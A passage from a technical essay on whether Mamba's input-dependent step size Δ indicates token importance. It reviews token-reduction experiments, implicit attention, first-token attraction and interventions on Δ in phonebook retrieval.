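Unrolling the recurrence gives a weighted sum, as it does for an LSTM:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i \cdot \Big(e^{A(\Delta_{j+1} + \dots + \Delta_i)} \odot \Delta_j B_j\Big)$$

The step size $\Delta_j$ is one factor in the weight. The write vector $B_j$ determines where in the state the token's content goes, and the read vector $C_i$ determines which part of the state reaches the output at token $i$. The step sizes of later tokens determine how much of the content has decayed by then.

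A token's influence also depends on parts of the model outside the recurrence. The convolution mixes neighbouring tokens into $x_j$ before the recurrence, and an output gate multiplies $y_i$ after it. This is a gate only in a loose sense, because its values can exceed 1 or fall slightly below 0. A connection that bypasses the recurrence also carries each token's vector to the next layer, so a token with a Δ of almost 0 in one layer can still have a large Δ in another.

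A small example shows how far Δ and contribution can differ. Take a state with two entries, an $A$ of −1 for both, and two tokens with $x = 1$. The first token has a Δ of 0.2 and the write vector (3, 0), and the second has a Δ of 1 and the write vector (0, 3). If the read vector at the second token is (1, 0), the output is

$$e^{-1} \times 0.2 \times 3 + 1 \times 0 \approx 0.22$$

The second token's content adds nothing to the output, although its Δ is five times as large as the first token's. The token still affects the output by erasing most of the first token's contribution. If its Δ were 0, the output would be 0.6.

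A single Δ also gates each entry of the state differently. By default, Gu and Dao start training with $A$ at −1, −2, −3 and so on, so in a state with 16 entries, a Δ of 0.1 keeps 90% of the first entry but only 20% of the last.

Averaging Δ over channels, as most importance scores do, brings back the scaling problem of LSTM gates. If we halve Δ in one channel, double that channel's $A$ and double the weights on its output, the prediction stays the same. When the step sizes are small, lowering the bias in $s_t$ can halve them almost exactly. Suppose one token has step sizes of 0.08 and 0.01 in two channels and another has 0.02 and 0.05. The first token has the higher average, 0.045 against 0.035. After we halve the first channel's step sizes, the second token has the higher average, 0.030 against 0.025, although the model's predictions are practically unchanged.

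### Dropping tokens with a low Δ

Despite these complications, there is a good reason to expect that a model can spare tokens with a low Δ. For small step sizes, the recurrence is approximately

$$h_t - h_{t-1} \approx \Delta_t\,(A \odot h_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t)$$

so a token with a tiny Δ barely changes the state of that layer. No comparable argument shows that a token with a large Δ matters to the output. A low Δ is thus better evidence that a layer made little use of a token than a high Δ is that it made much use of one.

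Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Token Reduction for Vision Mamba*, tested Δ on models that classify images. These models read an image as a sequence of patches, once forwards and once backwards. Ma and colleagues ranked the patches by Δ, summed over both directions and averaged over the channels. They left the highest-ranking patches alone and merged each of the lowest-ranking ones into the most similar middle-ranking patch. For each quantity used to rank the patches, the table shows the percentage of images that two models classified correctly after merging had cut computation by 40%. The class token is an extra token that represents the whole image.

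| Ranking | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 80.5 | 81.9 |
| Step size Δ | 75.4 | 80.3 |
| Write vector $B$ | 74.5 | 79.2 |
| Read vector $C$ | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| Hidden features | 72.6 | 79.5 |
| Similarity to the class token | 68.8 | 77.8 |

Δ is the best of the five, but it beats the runner-up by only about one point. Ma and colleagues suggest that Δ and $B$ together might do better still, which fits the formula for $\alpha_{ij}$. Their complete method also beat four earlier ones, the best of which reached 71.5% and 78.0%. Part of this lead comes from merging the low-ranking patches, since deleting them instead reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 75.4% to 74.0%. The comparison has no random ranking, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the models would have kept with an arbitrary selection of patches.

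Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, compare Δ with random selection in language models. Their method is meant to help Mamba handle texts much longer than those it was trained on. From a chosen layer onwards, it keeps only a fixed number of tokens, those with the highest Δ averaged over channels. They trained a model with 130 million parameters to find a five-digit code hidden in 2,000 tokens of encyclopedia text. Ordinary Mamba found the code every time in 8,000 tokens and 80% of the time in 16,000, but never in 32,000. When the method removed the tokens with lower Δ, the model found the code every time, even in 128,000 tokens. In one of the middle layers, Δ marked the code's exact location.

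In another task, the model had to pick the document that matched a query. With about as many documents as in training, it was right 68.3% of the time when it kept all tokens and 67.7% when it dropped some. With 100 documents, it was right 5.7% of the time when it kept all tokens and 37.0% when it dropped some. Ben-Kish and colleagues also measured how well larger models predicted the text of long books. Selecting tokens by Δ worked better than selecting them at random or by the size of their vectors, though the team considered vector size promising too.

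The reason for these gains suggests that tokens with a low Δ can matter as a group, even if each has little effect. Ben-Kish and colleagues trace Mamba's failure on long texts to the decay term, which depends on the sum of all later step sizes. With an $A$ of −1, a single token with a Δ of 0.001 removes 0.1% of the state, but 8,000 such tokens remove all but 0.03% of it, so together they can erase the code. If the model finds the code only after these tokens are removed, its earlier wrong answer depended on them, but a ranking of single tokens can't show this joint effect.

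The choice of layer also matters. When Ben-Kish and colleagues started dropping tokens at layer 8 of 24, the model failed completely to find the code, and it did best when they started at layer 12. Step sizes are generally larger in the early layers, where the researchers suspect that the tokens' vectors don't yet represent enough of the meaning. Step sizes are also larger in the last three layers, which the researchers consider unsuitable for dropping tokens. There is therefore little reason to colour a text by the Δ of an arbitrary layer.

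Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, worked with a model that answers questions about videos and combines Mamba layers with attention layers. In the Mamba layers, their score for a piece of the video is

$$\text{score}_i = \text{average of } \big|\Delta_i B_i \cdot C_m\big| \text{ over the words } m \text{ of the question}$$

so Δ is only one factor, and the score also depends on what the question's words read from the state. When they kept about a quarter of the video tokens, using such scores in all layers (and attention weights in the attention layers), average accuracy on three benchmarks was 61.98%, compared with 61.97% without any reduction. Using only the score of the first Mamba layer, it was 59.70%.

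They also tried the complete weight $\alpha_{mi}$, which includes decay, and accuracy fell by up to 8.1 points, even though this weight more accurately describes what passes from the video token to the question in that layer. Jiang and colleagues explain that decay brings the weight of early video tokens close to zero in some layers, however relevant their content is. Dropping such a token should do little harm in that layer, so the harm presumably arises in other layers that would have used it. A score that is accurate for one layer can therefore misjudge how much a token matters to the whole model.

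Jiang and colleagues made two further measurements that matter for any heat map of a Mamba model. They compared the importance rankings of successive layers and found low agreement throughout the hybrid model, so there is no single ranking to display. They also tested whether dropping a token removes its influence. They ran the model on all tokens up to a certain layer, then ran it again with only the tokens that this layer ranked highest, and compared the vectors of those tokens. In one setting, with 256 video frames, the vectors differed by an angle of 45.2° in the hybrid model and 22.2° in a transformer. The retained tokens had evidently absorbed information from the others before the cut. Even if the model stays accurate when a token is removed halfway through, its answer may still depend on that token, much as Skim-RNN's answers can depend on skimmed words.

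All three methods are in effect erasure tests and are open to the usual objections to such tests. Because they keep the tokens with high scores, they measure sufficiency but not comprehensiveness. They also measure accuracy over whole test sets. A model can keep its accuracy while relying on different tokens than before, and a score that works on average can be wrong about a particular prediction that someone wants to explain.

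### How training could make the gate selective

*A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under strong simplifications, training can make the gate favour relevant tokens. The model has a single Mamba layer without a convolution or output gate, followed by a small network that makes the prediction. The gate is $\sigma(w \cdot x_t)$, and $w$ starts at zero, so every gate starts at 0.5. Each token is a noisy copy of one of several patterns at right angles to each other. Two patterns, plus and minus, determine the label, and the rest are filler.

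In the first kind of data, the label is whichever of the two patterns occurs more often. During training, $w$ grows in the directions of plus and minus and hardly changes in the directions of the fillers. In the second kind, each sequence contains two plus tokens and two minus tokens, and the label is the pattern whose two tokens are closer together. Training on this data decreases the components of $w$ in the filler directions and leaves its components in the plus and minus directions almost unchanged.

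Both outcomes separate relevant tokens from fillers. In the first, gates stay near 0.5 for fillers and rise above that for relevant tokens. In the second, they stay near 0.5 for relevant tokens and fall below that for fillers. A gate near 0.5 therefore indicates a filler in one model and a relevant token in the other, so gate values can be interpreted only relative to other gates in the same model.

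The proof supports the dependence claim for types of token, since the gate comes to distinguish those that can affect the label from those that can't. But as in Fan's digit task, which tokens matter is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on context. The result also requires enough training examples. For the first kind, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the majority pattern's average lead, so halving the lead quadruples the number.

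### Implicit attention

Instead of reading Δ alone, one can compute the whole weight $\alpha_{ij}$, of which Δ is only one factor. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) treats these weights as an attention matrix, with one weight for every pair of tokens, and derives explanations from it. The matrices look similar to those of transformers of comparable size, and in both kinds of model the deeper layers connect more distant tokens. This resemblance doesn't show that the weights explain the model's output faithfully, because attention weights were themselves doubtful explanations in recurrent encoders. But the weights do include the write vector, the read vector and the decay, which Δ leaves out.

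Implicit attention weights can also be negative, because $C_i \cdot B_j$ can be, whereas Δ and ordinary attention weights are always positive. The sign shows whether a token pushes a channel's output up or down. Some analyses discard this information. For example, Ben-Kish and colleagues take absolute values when they measure how far back a layer reaches.

Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extend the implicit attention matrix to cover most components of the layer. They report that this gives better explanations than a narrower formulation proposed earlier for Mamba. This suggests that components outside the recurrence affect which tokens matter, and a heat map of Δ omits all of them.

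Their approach also covers RWKV and other gated recurrent networks, where they found it competitive with the best explanation methods for transformers. This is useful because some of these models have no counterpart to Δ. In the version of RWKV that Gu and Dao describe, the recurrence is the same at every token, so there is no input-dependent forgetting to display.

Even the full matrix treats the step sizes as fixed. In the two-token example, the second token has a weight of 0, although it reduces the output from 0.6 to 0.22 by erasing the first. *MambaLRP* (2024) instead applies layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba. The question of how to divide credit between a gate and its signal arises again here, because a token can affect the output through its Δ alone.

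### The pull of the first token

Implicit attention can also highlight a token for reasons largely unrelated to its meaning. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) computed the implicit attention matrices for the language model Falcon-Mamba-7B. In the early layers the weights are spread fairly evenly. In deeper layers they concentrate increasingly on the first token, and in the final layers it outweighs nearly all the others. A heat map from those layers would highlight the first word of the text, whatever it was. Transformers show the same effect.

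To explain it, Nguyen and colleagues analyse an idealised Mamba in which the layers form a continuous process and every token's vector has length 1. They prove that, for almost all starting points, the vectors of all later tokens approach either the first token's vector $x_1$ or its opposite, $-x_1$. The proof requires, among other things, that all channels compute Δ with the same weights.

The study is not about Δ as a measure of importance, but its theorem has a consequence for it. If $v$ is the vector of weights that produces the score $s_t$, every token in the limit has one of two step sizes:

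$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\,v \cdot x_1}\big) \quad \text{or} \quad \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-v \cdot x_1}\big)$$

With $v \cdot x_1 = 1$, these are 1.31 and 0.31. Δ could then separate the tokens into two groups but not rank them within a group, and a token's group would depend on the direction of its vector relative to the first token's. Real models have a finite number of layers and different weights in each channel, so their step sizes will vary more than this. Still, the result is another reason to distrust Δ in the deepest layers.

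### Changing Δ at ten tokens

The experiments described so far remove tokens or analyse weights. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, changed the step sizes and left the tokens in place, an intervention missing from tests on LSTM gates. They used two large language models built on Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba in which groups of channels share a step size. The larger model has 56 layers with 128 groups each, so every token has 7,168 step sizes.

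The models receive a name, then a phonebook with up to several hundred entries, and must give the number that belongs to the name. Since the name comes first, a model could in principle ignore all the other entries, but Mamba does badly when the phonebook is long. When Yarden and colleagues put the word "target" in front of the right entry, the larger model's accuracy on long phonebooks more than doubled, and Δ distinguished the target's digits from other digits earlier and more clearly.

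Next they ran the models on the phonebook without the flag but replaced Δ at the target number's ten digits with the values from the flagged version. Accuracy rose nearly to the flagged level. When they put the unflagged values into the flagged version, accuracy fell to the unflagged level. Multiplying the original Δ at these ten digits by a constant could make the answers almost always right, or almost always wrong if the constant was below 1.

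These results show that the prediction depends strongly on Δ at the right tokens, but not that Δ is normally high there. To find out, Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell target digits from other digits, using either the tokens' vectors or their Δ values in each layer. With the flag, the classifiers could identify the target from the vectors within one or two layers. Without it, this took nearly ten layers, and identifying the target from Δ took several more. The delay arises because Δ depends only on the current token's vector, so lower layers first have to add the information that this entry matches the name to that vector. A GRU's gates also receive the previous state, which could contain the name.

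Yarden and colleagues then replaced the step sizes in the first layer only, then in the first two layers, and so on. Accuracy improved mainly as they added the early and middle layers, and in the earlier of these layers the original step sizes did not yet reflect which entry was the target. So Δ does not mark the relevant tokens in some of the layers where it most influences the answer.

A model that gives the right ten-digit number must have used those digits, since a guess would succeed once in ten billion attempts. If Δ barely distinguishes them in the layers that store the number, a heat map of those layers misses tokens the answer depends on, even when the answer is correct. The evidence is incomplete because the reported step sizes are averages over all phonebooks, including those where the model failed. Step sizes may distinguish the digits better when the model succeeds, and comparing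 the two groups would show whether they do.

In deeper layers, the step sizes reflect which entry is the target, but replacing them there added little accuracy. A heat map of these layers could look more convincing than one of earlier layers, with strong colours on the right digits, even though the step sizes have less effect on the answer.
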